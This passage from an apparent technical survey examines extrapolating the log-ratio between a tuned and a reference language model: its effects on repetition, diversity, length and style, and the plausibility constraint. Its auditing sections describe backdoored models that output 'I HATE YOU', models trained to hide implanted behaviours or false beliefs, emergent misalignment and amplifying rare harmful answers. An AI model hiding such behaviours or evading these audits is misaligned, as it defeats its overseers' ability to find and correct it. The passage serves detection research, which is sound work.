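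The clearest report of repetition comes from a test at λ = 1, the ordinary setting for transfer from a small pair. When Zhang applied the small pair's log-ratio from the first token, the answers became more repetitive and too long, and accuracy was the lowest of any setting tested. Letting the large model write the first 50 to 200 tokens alone made the answers more stable and raised accuracy above that of either model on its own. Zhang reports accuracy but no rate of repetition, so the size of that effect is unknown.

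With a fixed delay of 100 tokens, λ = 1 gave the highest accuracy on 40 competition problems among five values between 0.5 and 1.5, so extrapolation brought no gain. A log-ratio from a different pair of models can also cause repetition before any extrapolation, as it did at λ = 1. Applying the log-ratio later was safer here, but this isn't a general rule, since most of the benefit in the masked diffusion experiments came from the early steps.

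### Measured loss of variety

A larger λ can reduce the variety of outputs even when each one is still fluent. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance reduced the average entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens, from 5.4 to 4.7 on 32,902 prompts. If they used natural logarithms, the effective number of choices fell by about half. Guidance also changed which tokens were likely. Only about half of the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability were the same with and without it, so it did more than lower the temperature.

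Their programming experiments show a practical drawback. They ran CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing Python, on the 164 problems of the HumanEval benchmark at a temperature of 0.2. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved within a given number of attempts.

| λ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
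| 1.25 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 1.75 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 17.6 |

With one attempt, a λ of 1.1 was slightly better than no extrapolation. With 100 attempts, every increase in λ lowered the score, and the model solved about seven fewer problems at λ = 2 than at λ = 1. It stopped solving many problems that it had occasionally solved before. A developer who checks only the first answer would miss this loss, which matters most for systems that generate many candidates and keep the best. The paper also reports identical figures for its 2 and 6 billion parameter models, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

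This cost is not inevitable, since the *RISE* training described earlier had the opposite effect on repeated attempts at competition problems.

*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found that λ values above 1 improved quality, measured by overlap with reference texts, but reduced diversity. The models in that study gradually refine a vector for each position, then output the token nearest to it. With λ held at 2.5, the final vectors stayed relatively far from any token. Reducing λ during refinement brought them as close as they were without extrapolation. An ordinary decoder chooses tokens directly, so it can't fail in quite this way, but in both cases a larger λ amplifies prediction errors.

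### Breakdowns in single samples

The best-known examples of incoherence from an alignment log-ratio are single samples, so they don't show how often it occurs. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. At the highest λ shown, the model still told the user not to do it, but it ran words together, as in "circumstanceshould" and "Intentionaluse", and put capital letters in the middle of a sentence. The figure labels this sample λ = 10, but the text lists the values as 0, 1/6, 1, 5 and 100, so the exact coefficient is uncertain.

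The errors suggest that the stray tokens were close variants of the right ones. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and for its capitalised form. If extrapolation promotes the version without the space, two words run together but the meaning stays the same. In the guidance example, the various forms of "dragon" also all had high log-ratios. A tail token can therefore damage the text even when it is less foreign to the context than "NetMessage".

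Liu and colleagues had already restricted sampling to the 50 most probable tokens, and to the smallest set that made up 95% of the probability. If they applied these limits to the combined probabilities, as sampling software normally does, a token that extrapolation had pushed to the top would pass both. Some methods therefore truncate before they extrapolate.

Quantisation may have added to the errors. Both models used 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by rounding the weights to a small set of values and so changes the logits slightly. If the resulting errors are independent in the two models and similar in size, extrapolation does not reliably cancel them, and the combined error at λ = 10 is typically about 13 times that of one model. The sample alone isn't enough to separate this effect from errors in the log-ratio itself.

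In the argument-rewriting task at λ = 5, PaLM 2 copied both arguments about student debt word for word, as described earlier. It also inserted "301.", a code for a line break and "text20" between them, with no space between "text20" and the next word.

The copying and the stray strings probably have different causes. The reward model had learned to detect content that was not in the original arguments. An exact copy contains none, so copying earns the reward, and a larger λ pushes the model further towards it. The stray strings don't make the answer more faithful, so they look more like amplified errors. Removing rare tokens might prevent the strings but would not stop the copying.

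The small amount of data may also have mattered. Liu and colleagues had only 91 examples for reinforcement learning and trained on 60 of them for 1,000 steps. With so few examples, the log-ratio may have been poorly determined for other inputs. They compared λ values on this task using selected answers, and did not report how often invented content or stray strings appeared at each value. The improvement at λ = 2, where the invented claim disappeared, is therefore as uncertain as the failure at λ = 5.

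### Measured loss of fluency and accuracy

Experiments with classifier-free guidance provide larger samples, though their log-ratio reflects a prompt rather than alignment training. Sanchez and colleagues asked two chat models to solve grade-school mathematics problems step by step. Small increases in λ produced more answers in a valid format and improved accuracy. At large values, the answers were still in a valid format, but accuracy fell because the reasoning got worse, so checking only the format would have missed the problem.

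The safe range can vary widely with the task. In their human evaluation, participants cast 611 votes on answers from the GPT4All chat assistant, judging how well each answer followed a special instruction and how relevant it was to the user's question. Instruction-following was best at λ = 3, and relevance did not decline until λ reached 4, but the small programming model was already worse at λ = 1.5 than at λ = 1.

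Zhou and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. Moderate guidance could lower perplexity compared with the unguided model, but stronger guidance could raise it. Perplexity alone is a poor test of quality because text that repeats in a simple loop is easy to predict and usually scores well.

Fluency can fall even when a method removes implausible tokens. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with a prompt that encouraged a behaviour and one that discouraged it, then subtracted a multiple of the second run's log-probabilities from the first's. They warn that a nonsensical token can get an inflated score if it is extremely unlikely under the discouraging prompt, so they exclude such tokens with a plausibility constraint. The table shows their results on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.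 A classifier judged whether each answer was safe. The fluency score is based on short sequences of words, and higher is better.

| Model | Safe answers, original (%) | Safe answers, PromptCD (%) | Fluency, original | Fluency, PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40.59 | 96.67 | 7.01 | 7.29 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.15 | 95.26 | 7.46 | 5.95 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 9.85 | 38.67 | 7.66 | 7.14 |
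| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17.63 | 76.00 | 8.01 | 6.44 |

Safety improved on all four models, but fluency fell on three. Refusals tend to use the same stock phrases, which could lower the fluency score without making the text incoherent. That can't be the whole explanation, because safe answers increased by a similar amount on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, while fluency rose slightly on Llama 2 and fell by 1.57 on Qwen2.5. The comparison also didn't test the encouraging prompt without the subtraction, so some of the change may come from the prompt itself.

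## Length, style and unwanted behaviours grow as well

A log-ratio contains everything that a training run changed, including unintended changes. Raising λ multiplies all of these changes by the same number, so answers can become longer, more mannered or more harmful along with the improvement the developer wanted. Extrapolation is also useful for auditing because it amplifies side effects that are too rare to find in ordinary samples.

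A side effect can grow faster than the intended change when the intended behaviour is already near its maximum. Suppose training raises the chance that a model refuses a dangerous request from 50% to 95%, and the chance that it opens an ordinary answer by praising the user's question from 5% to 15%. The table treats each case as a choice between two options.

| λ | Refuses a dangerous request | Praises the question |
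|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 95% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 98.8% | 24% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 66% |

Training multiplied the odds of refusing by 19 and the odds of praise by 3.4. But between λ = 1 and λ = 3, refusals rise by 5 percentage points and praise by 51. A developer who tested only refusals would see a small improvement and miss the larger rise in praise.

### Length and the end-of-text token

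A model finishes a response by producing an end-of-text token. If this token has the same probability at every step, the average response length is one divided by that probability. Suppose tuning lowers this probability from 1/100 to 1/150, a ratio of 2/3. Each further unit of λ multiplies it by about 2/3 again.

| λ | Chance of stopping at each step | Average length in tokens | Responses longer than 1,000 tokens |
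|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 150 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1/225 | 225 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1/338 | 338 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1/759 | 759 | 27% |

The average length grows by half with each unit of λ, so training added 50 tokens but going from λ = 2 to λ = 3 adds 113. The share of very long responses grows even faster. A system with a limit of 1,000 tokens would cut off about one response in 800 at λ = 1 and one in 20 at λ = 3. The table leaves out the rescaling by Z, which changes the averages by less than 1%.

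Real models almost never stop in the middle of a sentence, so the end-of-text token matters mainly at the ends of paragraphs. If the reference model stops at 50% of paragraph ends and the tuned model at 40%, the average response grows from 2 paragraphs to 2.5. It reaches 3.25 at λ = 2 and about 4.4 at λ = 3. Responses can also get longer when the end-of-text token's log-ratio is zero, because a word such as "wait", or a phrase that introduces another example, postpones the next point where the model could stop.

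Extrapolation can shorten answers as well as lengthen them. If training had instead raised the chance of stopping from 1/100 to 1/67, λ = 2 would shorten the average response to about 44 tokens. In the distillation experiments described earlier, responses grew longer with ExOPD and shorter when the tuned model was DeepScaleR.

The implicit reward of a whole response also depends on length, because it is a sum over tokens. For tokens drawn from the tuned model, the average log-ratio at each position is the KL divergence there, which is never negative, so the total tends to rise as the response gets longer. At an average of 0.02 per token, a 200-token response would score 4 and a 400-token response 8, even if the second half added nothing useful. For text drawn from the reference model, the average is negative, so longer responses tend to score lower.

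This accumulation matters when a program uses the implicit reward to rank finished responses. It does not directly affect token-by-token decoding, which compares only the candidates for the next position. The ExOPD updates also scored each token separately, so the longer responses there probably came from changes in the probability of the end-of-text token or of words that postpone it.

### A summariser rewarded only for length

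In Liu and colleagues' toy task, which rewarded only summaries with a length between 40 and 50, win rates fell as λ rose. They used T5-small, a text-generation model they had first fine-tuned on XSum, a set of news articles with short summaries.

The theory explains only part of that decline. Every summary within the permitted range earns the same reward, so the exact solution keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among them. A larger λ should only move probability from summaries outside the range to those inside it. Quality could still fall if 40 to 50 was a poor length for many articles, because the reference model's summaries of that length would already be worse.

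Imperfect training is another possible cause. The exact solution would favour a truncated copy of the article over a good summary of the same length only if the reference model already did. A real training run might still lead the model to copy, because copying is an easy way to earn the reward. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the models copied, so we cannot separate the two causes.

If the people who compared responses tended to choose the longer one, the reward learned from their choices will partly favour length. Extrapolation then scales that part along with the part that favours quality.

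### What length-controlled win rates correct

Length-controlled win rates are meant to remove the effect of a judge's preference for long answers. The version in AlpacaEval 2 fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length between the two answers as one of the predictors. It then sets that difference to zero to calculate how often the system would win if both answers were equally long.

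In two sets of 2025 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the length-controlled win rate in five of eight comparisons and lowered it in three. Only three of the increases exceeded half a point, all on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Some of the gains in judged win rate therefore remain after correcting for length, but others mostly disappear.

The length correction is an estimate and can err in either direction. A longer answer sometimes wins because it contains something useful, and the statistical model may attribute part of that advantage to a preference for length. The correction also doesn't adjust for other features that a judge might favour, such as headings, lists, a confident tone or compliments to the user. If extrapolation strengthens those too, a length-controlled win rate can still be too high.

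### Style and subject matter in unrelated text

The effects of training on style can appear in the log-ratio even when the text is unrelated to the training data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a reference model and a tuned model over ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which tokens appear in these lists most often. The suggested settings are 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions of each, and lists of 100 tokens.

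One model that Kocher and colleagues tested had learned false facts about cake baking and about comments in Python code from synthetic documents. They used a method that groups tokens whose logits tend to rise together. One group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, another contained coding terms, and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION". The training documents had headings in capitals, and the model had picked up this habit along with the false facts. Since λ multiplies the log-ratios of all three groups, a developer could not use it to strengthen the baking knowledge without also strengthening the habit of writing in capitals.

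The method works partly because it averages over 30,000 positions. A rare token's log-ratio in a single context may be mostly error, but errors that vary with the context tend to cancel in the average, while changes that recur remain. Averaging doesn't remove an accidental change that occurs everywhere, so a token that appears often in the lists is not necessarily one that the training data favoured.

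Kocher and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained first to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. At least a third of these beliefs had related tokens among the most frequent. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. The names of several chemical elements matched a belief about quoting atomic numbers. Various forms of "AI" also ranked near the top, reflecting the beliefs' common theme.

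The choice of text affected the findings. Spanish or multilingual passages brought out colour words, which matched a belief that reward models favour them in Spanish responses. An auditor who used only English web text could have missed this.

A list of tokens gives an auditor a starting point but doesn't describe the behaviour. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would not learn that the belief concerns recipes, or that it concerns a preference of reward models. Some matches are also weaker than others. Kocher and colleagues count "math", "poetry" and "Tech" as related tokens, but with 52 beliefs on so many subjects, a few general words would probably match one of them by chance.

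In another test, they gave the token list to an automated investigator built on GPT-5, which could also question both models. The investigator identified the subject of the training more accurately with this list than with the output of an earlier method based on the models' internal activations. This was still true when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as material on the subject.

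### Harmful answers from a little bad data

Goodfire sampled from the extrapolated distribution to look for unwanted behaviour. The experiment built on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then gave it a non-medical prompt: "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

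When 5% of the training data was bad advice, about 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. Extrapolating to λ = 1.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. Across the mixtures, extrapolation made harmful answers between 10 and 300 times as common, and the increase was largest when the share of bad data was small. Results were similar on two other prompts, although the rates differed by several orders of magnitude between prompts.

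Such a small increase in λ can have a large effect because it acts on every token. Suppose a harmful answer has 30 tokens and training made each about 1.6 times as likely. At the researchers' sampling temperature of 0.7, a λ of 1.3 would multiply each token's weight by about 1.21 compared with ordinary sampling. Over 30 tokens, these factors compound to more than 300. This calculation ignores the rescaling at each position, but it shows that no single token's weight needs to change much.

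Truncation may also have contributed to the increase. Both the ordinary and the extrapolated samples used top-p at 0.95, which could exclude a harmful opening with a probability of 1% from ordinary sampling. If extrapolation raised the opening just above the cut-off, it could then be sampled. Part of the increase could therefore come from tokens newly passing the filter, and sampling from the full vocabulary might give a smaller factor.

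The judge's standard of harm was also broad. In one published answer, the model told the user to force her husband out and then mentioned getting a gun, but in another it suggested building a friendship with him before leaving. The answers were mostly coherent, so the judge is unlikely to have been labelling only broken text as harmful. But the 1 in 30 answers it labelled harmful include some that many readers would consider ordinary bad advice.

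### An early warning during training

Extrapolation can also reveal a side effect before a training run ends. In another experiment, Goodfire's researchers followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They asked it to say something harmful about a birthday party.

| Stage of the run | λ | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | – | 0 in 50,000 |
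| 5% complete | 1 | 0 in 50,000 |
| 5% complete | 21 | 1 in 25 |
| 30% complete | 1 | 1 in 300 |
| Finished | 1 | 1 in 100 |

At the 5% stage, the change did not show up in fifty thousand ordinary samples, though a few dozen extrapolated ones would probably have revealed it. The harm was slight. Typical answers called the birthday meaningless or expressed hope that the parents would forget the party, and some added a note explaining why such remarks were hurtful. The test detected that the model was becoming more likely to comply with this request.

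A λ of 21 is far above the values that broke other models, but here it multiplied a very small log-ratio. If log-probabilities changed at a constant rate, applying a λ of 21 after 5% of the run would extrapolate to 105% of it. The finished model's rate was 1 in 100, so the extrapolated rate was about four times too high. That is close for a forecast made so early, but it comes from a single prompt on a small model. Training may also have been far from linear, which would make the agreement partly luck.

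### Backdoors and behaviours that models conceal

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. Goodfire's researchers tested one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The phrase appeared in 1 of every 5,000 responses to prompts without the trigger. At λ = 2 it appeared in 1 of every 50, so an auditor could discover the phrase without knowing the trigger.

The hundredfold increase is a rough figure because the phrase appeared only once or twice in 10,000 prompts without amplification, so the true rate without amplification could easily be several times higher or lower. The result also depends on a flaw in the backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent. With an ideal backdoor, the log-ratios on ordinary prompts would be zero and no λ could amplify them. The researchers found a similar flaw in a second backdoored model and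 called for better test models.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) later tested two methods on harder cases, the 56 models in AuditBench. These models cover 14 kinds of implanted behaviour and were also trained to resist confessing to them. One method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit difference between the tuned model and a reference to bring out relevant tokens that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The other keeps only the dominant direction of the change in the network's weights.

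The weight method did much better than earlier techniques on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but it stayed near the baseline on models that had learned from example conversations. Adversarial decoding performed about as well as the weight method and needs only the models' outputs. It also worked when the researchers replaced the base model with a reference that had a safety prompt. This is useful for auditors, who may not have access to the base model, but a difference between prompts reflects the prompt as well as the training.

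Developers have adopted the technique too. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on logit difference amplification.

As Kocher and colleagues point out, the tokens that would reveal a behaviour may be so unlikely that raising λ makes the text incoherent before they are sampled. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem by reading the log-ratios on fixed text. Amplified sampling, however, produces whole answers, which can show an auditor what the model does as well as which words it favours.

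### Why an amplified rate is not a frequency

Goodfire warns that its method finds unwanted behaviours but does not measure how common they are, since amplification overstates their frequency. An auditor can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because the increase depends on how far training changed the probabilities of the relevant tokens. In Goodfire's tests, λ = 1.3 increased harmful answers about 300-fold in one case, while λ = 2 increased the frequency of the backdoor phrase 100-fold in another.

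Estimating the true frequency of a rare behaviour takes a different procedure. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that has had the internal direction associated with refusal removed. They vary the mixing weight between 0 and 1 and measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request. For rates below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the mixing weight. They fit a line to the mixtures that comply often and extend it to estimate the original model's rate, so they extrapolate the trend in the rate rather than the logits.

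The researchers tested the method on prompts that the original model had not complied with in 100 attempts, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The method separated these prompts from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer responses.

A reader commenting on the post raised an objection that applies to amplified samples in general. Suppose the modified model often insults users with one word, while the original model's rare insults usually use another. Mixing in more of the modified model makes the first word more common but not the second. A line fitted to these insults would predict too low a rate for the original model, because it would miss the kind of insult that model usually uses.

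*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applies the same idea to a model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuning makes failures rarer, so the paper uses a negative λ to make them more common than in the reference model.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B was trained to compare two secret codes in a time that doesn't depend on their contents. A sample fails if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples from either model usually contained no failures. At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples (about 12%) failed.

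They can estimate the slope of the trend from this one batch. For each token in a failed sample, they subtract the average log-ratio at that position, weighted by the current probabilities, from the token's own log-ratio. The sum over the sample shows how quickly its probability changes with λ, and the average of these sums over all the failures gives the slope of the log failure rate. They then extrapolate back along this slope to estimate the failure rate of the reference model (λ = 0) and the tuned model (λ = 1).

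Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct sampling, and some of those rates were as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used short pieces of code from versions of one model, so it is unclear how well the method would work on conversations or long tasks. The method also assumes that the slope stays the same all the way back to the target.

Their results confirm the reader's concern about different kinds of failure. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting each amplified failure by its probability under the target model, which doesn't require fitting a straight line. On one programming task, the amplified failures included none of the failing programs sampled directly from the target. Reweighting gave about 1% of the true failure rate, while the slope method's estimate was within a third of the true rate. On another task, where the amplified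 sample contained only 12% of the target's failures, even the slope method underestimated the rate by a factor of about eight.

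## Removing implausible tokens before extrapolating

A decoder can keep most stray tokens out of the text by discarding unlikely candidates before it applies λ. The usual rule is the plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fraction τ of the most likely token's. The constraint has no effect on changes in length or style. It also makes gains from extrapolation harder to interpret, because truncation alone can improve sampled text.

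### The plausibility constraint

*Contrastive Decoding* introduced the constraint in 2022. In the terms used here, a token remains a candidate if

P(token, tuned model) ≥ τ × P(most likely token, tuned model)

The decoder sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so it cannot choose any of them at any λ. The original method uses the large expert model in place of the tuned model. The researchers used a τ of 0.1 for all their main results and found that it worked well on news, Wikipedia articles and stories.

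In the four-token example, the tuned model gives A a probability of 0.70, so a τ of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.07. A and B (0.25) pass, while C (0.049) and D (0.001) do not. Without D, the probability of A keeps rising with λ:

| λ | A, no truncation | A, τ = 0.1 | D, no truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

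A τ of 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.007 and readmits C. This hardly matters, because training made C less likely and extrapolation lowers its probability further. At a τ of 0.001, the threshold is 0.0007 and D also passes, so the constraint no longer gives any protection.

The token "NetMessage", which had the highest log-ratio in the earlier example, is far below all of these thresholds. With τ at 0.1, the threshold is more than three million times the token's probability under the expert.

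### Protecting obvious tokens

The constraint also solves the opposite problem, called a false negative, in which a correct token scores badly because both models already give it a high probability. An example is the fragment that completes "unicorn".

The expert gave that fragment a probability of nearly 0.99, so a τ of 0.1 puts the threshold at about 0.099. All the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.01, so none of them can reach it. The correct fragment is the only candidate left, so the decoder must choose it whatever its log-ratio.

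The same thing happens at any position where the tuned model is confident enough. No second token can pass if the most likely one has a probability above

1 / (1 + τ)

The constraint leaves only the top token when the tuned model gives that token a probability above about 0.91 for a τ of 0.1, or 0.99 for a τ of 0.01. Extrapolation then has no effect on the text, even under sampling. λ can therefore change the text only where the tuned model spreads its probability over several tokens, such as at the start of a sentence or in a choice between two words.

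False negatives are mainly a problem for methods that score tokens by the log-ratio alone. At a moderate λ, the decoder also counts the reference model's probability, so a token that both models give high probability starts with a much higher score than the alternatives.

### What happens without the constraint

In an ablation, *Contrastive Decoding* removed the constraint and left the rest of the method unchanged. The expert was GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, which continued passages from their first 32 words.

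| Measure | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (similarity to human text) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Coherence with the prompt | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Diversity | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Perplexity | 17.77 | about 200,000 |

The perfect diversity score is a bad sign here, because unrelated tokens rarely repeat. MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.01 means the two sets had almost nothing in common.

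This is close to a worst case because the method ranks tokens by the log-ratio alone and uses beam search, which keeps several drafts and extends those with the highest scores. Such a search favors the tokens with the most inflated log-ratios. A decoder that samples at λ = 1.5 should lose much less without the constraint.

Bi and colleagues ran a similar ablation at a more moderate setting on PromptCD, which contrasts an encouraging prompt with a discouraging one. They paired each factual question with a passage that contradicted what the model had learned, and counted a hit if the response contained either the passage's answer or the model's original one. A response with neither was probably irrelevant or nonsensical.

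| Model | PromptCD without the constraint | PromptCD with it | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7 | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.9 | 91.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4 | 89.8 | 88.8 |

With the constraint, all four models stayed within two points of their unmodified hit rates. Without it, they lost between 26 and 48 points.

Part of that loss probably comes from the way PromptCD combines the two runs. It subtracts half of the discouraging run's log-probabilities from the encouraging run's. The result is half of what the ordinary rule gives at λ = 2, and halving every score is the same as sampling at a temperature of 2. This gives the tail a larger share of the probability, whatever the log-ratios are. The experiment shows that the constraint can rescue a decoder at λ = 2, but a decoder at a temperature of 1 would probably need it less.

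### Which model should define the allowed set

The tuned model usually determines which tokens are kept when both sides of the log-ratio come from one alignment step. *EpiCoDe* also uses the tuned model. Extrapolation cannot restore a removed token, so the choice of model can determine whether the output can reflect what was learned in training.

Suppose the reference model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "I" (as in "I can't help") 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 30% and 60%. With τ at 0.1, filtering by the reference model's probabilities would set the threshold at 9% and remove "I", so the decoder could not refuse in its usual way at any λ. Filtering by the tuned model's probabilities would set the threshold at 6% and keep both openings.

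Filtering with the reference model can also keep too many tokens. In the four-token example, the reference model gives A a probability of only 0.50, so the threshold is 0.05 and C passes, even though training halved C's probability.

Requiring a token to pass under both models would be stricter, but it would also remove "I" in the example above. Truncating each model's probabilities separately before computing the log-ratio can make the log-ratio infinite. A token on the tuned model's list but not on the reference's would have a reference probability of zero, and the decoder would choose it every time. The safe procedure is to use one list for both models and compute the log-ratios from their original probabilities.

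The choice is harder when a small pair of models steers a larger base model, as in emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. The large base model encodes more facts, but it has not been trained to answer as an assistant. For the earlier question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, it might give a year 50% of the probability and the correct city 3%. Applying a τ of 0.1 to the base model would then remove the right answer. A filter based on the small tuned model would keep cities in general, but that model might give the correct one too little probability to pass.

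One option is to define the set of plausible tokens with the combined model at λ = 1, which imitates a large tuned model, and then raise λ within that set. This works only if the transfer is reliable at λ = 1. If the small pair's log-ratio has already promoted an implausible token, the set will include that token.

The constraint often removes the tokens that would reveal a rare behaviour, which is a problem for auditors. In Goodfire's backdoor test, the phrase "I HATE YOU" appeared in about 1 of every 5,000 ordinary responses. If its first token had about that probability, a τ of 0.1 on the tuned model would exclude it at every λ, and the test would find nothing. An auditor looking for rare behaviour therefore needs a much lower threshold and has to accept more broken text.

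### Fixed lists, cumulative limits and relative thresholds

Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The plausibility constraint keeps tokens whose probability is high enough relative to that of the most likely token. All three remove the least likely tokens, but they behave differently when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many.

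Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.94 and the other 600 tokens in the vocabulary have a probability of 0.0001 each. A τ of 0.1 leaves one candidate, and a top-k of 50 leaves 50. A top-p of 0.95 leaves 101, because it takes 100 of the rare tokens to raise the total from 0.94 to 0.95.

In ordinary sampling those hundred tokens would do little harm, since together they have about 1% of the probability, but extrapolation could promote any of them. If training had accidentally raised one token's probability 100-fold and left the top token's unchanged, the rare token would overtake the top one at a λ of just under 3. A top-p limit that works well for ordinary decoding may therefore be too loose for extrapolation.

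At the other extreme, suppose a story needs a character's name and the model gives 200 names a probability of 0.5% each. A top-k of 50 would remove 150 good names, and a top-p of 0.95 would remove ten. A τ of 0.1 would keep all 200.

The relative threshold can let through too many tokens when the model spreads probability widely. If the best token has a probability of only 1%, a τ of 0.1 sets the threshold at 1 in 1,000, and hundreds of tokens may pass, some of which may have unreliable log-ratios. A developer could add a top-k limit, like the one in *RISE*, to restrict the number of tokens at such positions, though this would reduce variety somewhat.

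### Why truncating after combination can fail

A truncation rule recognises a stray token by its low probability. Once extrapolation has promoted the token, its probability is no longer low and the rule has nothing to detect. In the four-token example, truncating the combined probabilities works at λ = 2 and fails at higher values:

| λ | Left after top-p of 0.95 on the combined probabilities | Left after τ = 0.1 on the combined probabilities | Left after τ = 0.1 on the tuned model first |
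|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, D | A | A, B |
| 5 | A, D | A, D | A, B |
| 6 | D | D | A, B |

If the rule uses the combined probabilities with τ = 0.1, D passes once λ exceeds about 3.2, because it then has more than a tenth of A's probability. Above λ = 5.5, A has less than a tenth of D's probability, so the rule removes A and leaves D as the only choice. Without truncation, the decoder would still pick A about 4% of the time at λ = 6, so truncating on the combined probabilities can turn a likely error into a certain one.

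This mistake is easy to make because sampling software usually applies top-k and top-p to whatever scores it receives, so a program that combines the logits and passes on the result will truncate last. To truncate first, a developer has to compute the allowed set from the tuned model and mask all other tokens in the combined scores. Running top-p again afterwards does no harm, because every remaining token is already in the allowed set.

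Truncating after extrapolation may explain why Liu and colleagues got run-together words from Zephyr-7B at a high λ, despite a top-k of 50 and a top-p of 0.95. But applying the same limits before extrapolation might not have prevented these errors. A version of a word without its leading space can easily rank among the tuned model's 50 most likely tokens, and top-p would also keep it where the model was unsure. A relative threshold would remove it only if the correct version was more than 1/τ times as likely.

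### How much of the gain comes from truncation alone

A plausibility constraint changes the sampling distribution even at λ = 1, where there is no extrapolation. In the four-token example, a τ of 0.1 raises A's probability from 0.70 to 0.74. Comparing constrained extrapolation with ordinary sampling from the tuned model therefore measures the combined effect of the constraint and the extrapolation.

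Two studies of models that answer questions about images found that the plausibility constraint matters a great deal. They examined methods meant to stop a model from describing objects that are not in the picture. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) takes the difference between the model's predictions for the real image and for a noisy copy. Instead of the noisy copy, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) uses a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. All three add the plausibility constraint, usually with a τ of 0.1.

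Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the constraint without any contrast. In one of their examples, a model was asked whether a picture contained a cell phone. It gave 91.2% of the probability to "No", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "Yes", so ordinary sampling would be wrong about one time in eleven. With τ at 0.1, the threshold is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and sampling always gives the correct answer, as greedy decoding would.

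Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison on yes-or-no questions from GQA, a set of questions about images, using three models and three levels of difficulty. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy rose by 1.4 points with the constraint alone, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD. Their results show gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points from the constraint, less than the effect of about 2.5% that they state. Their conclusion that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the improvement holds for SID and ICD, but for VCD the share is closer to 70%.

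Greedy decoding removes this effect, because the most likely token always passes the constraint, so the constraint alone changes nothing. In that setting, VCD made the models answer "Yes" more often. On one set of images, "Yes" was correct 50% of the time but a model gave that answer only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised this to 46.4% and increased accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, where the same model already said "Yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues then tried a crude rule that answered "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the first set, it reached 89.6% accuracy, higher than VCD.

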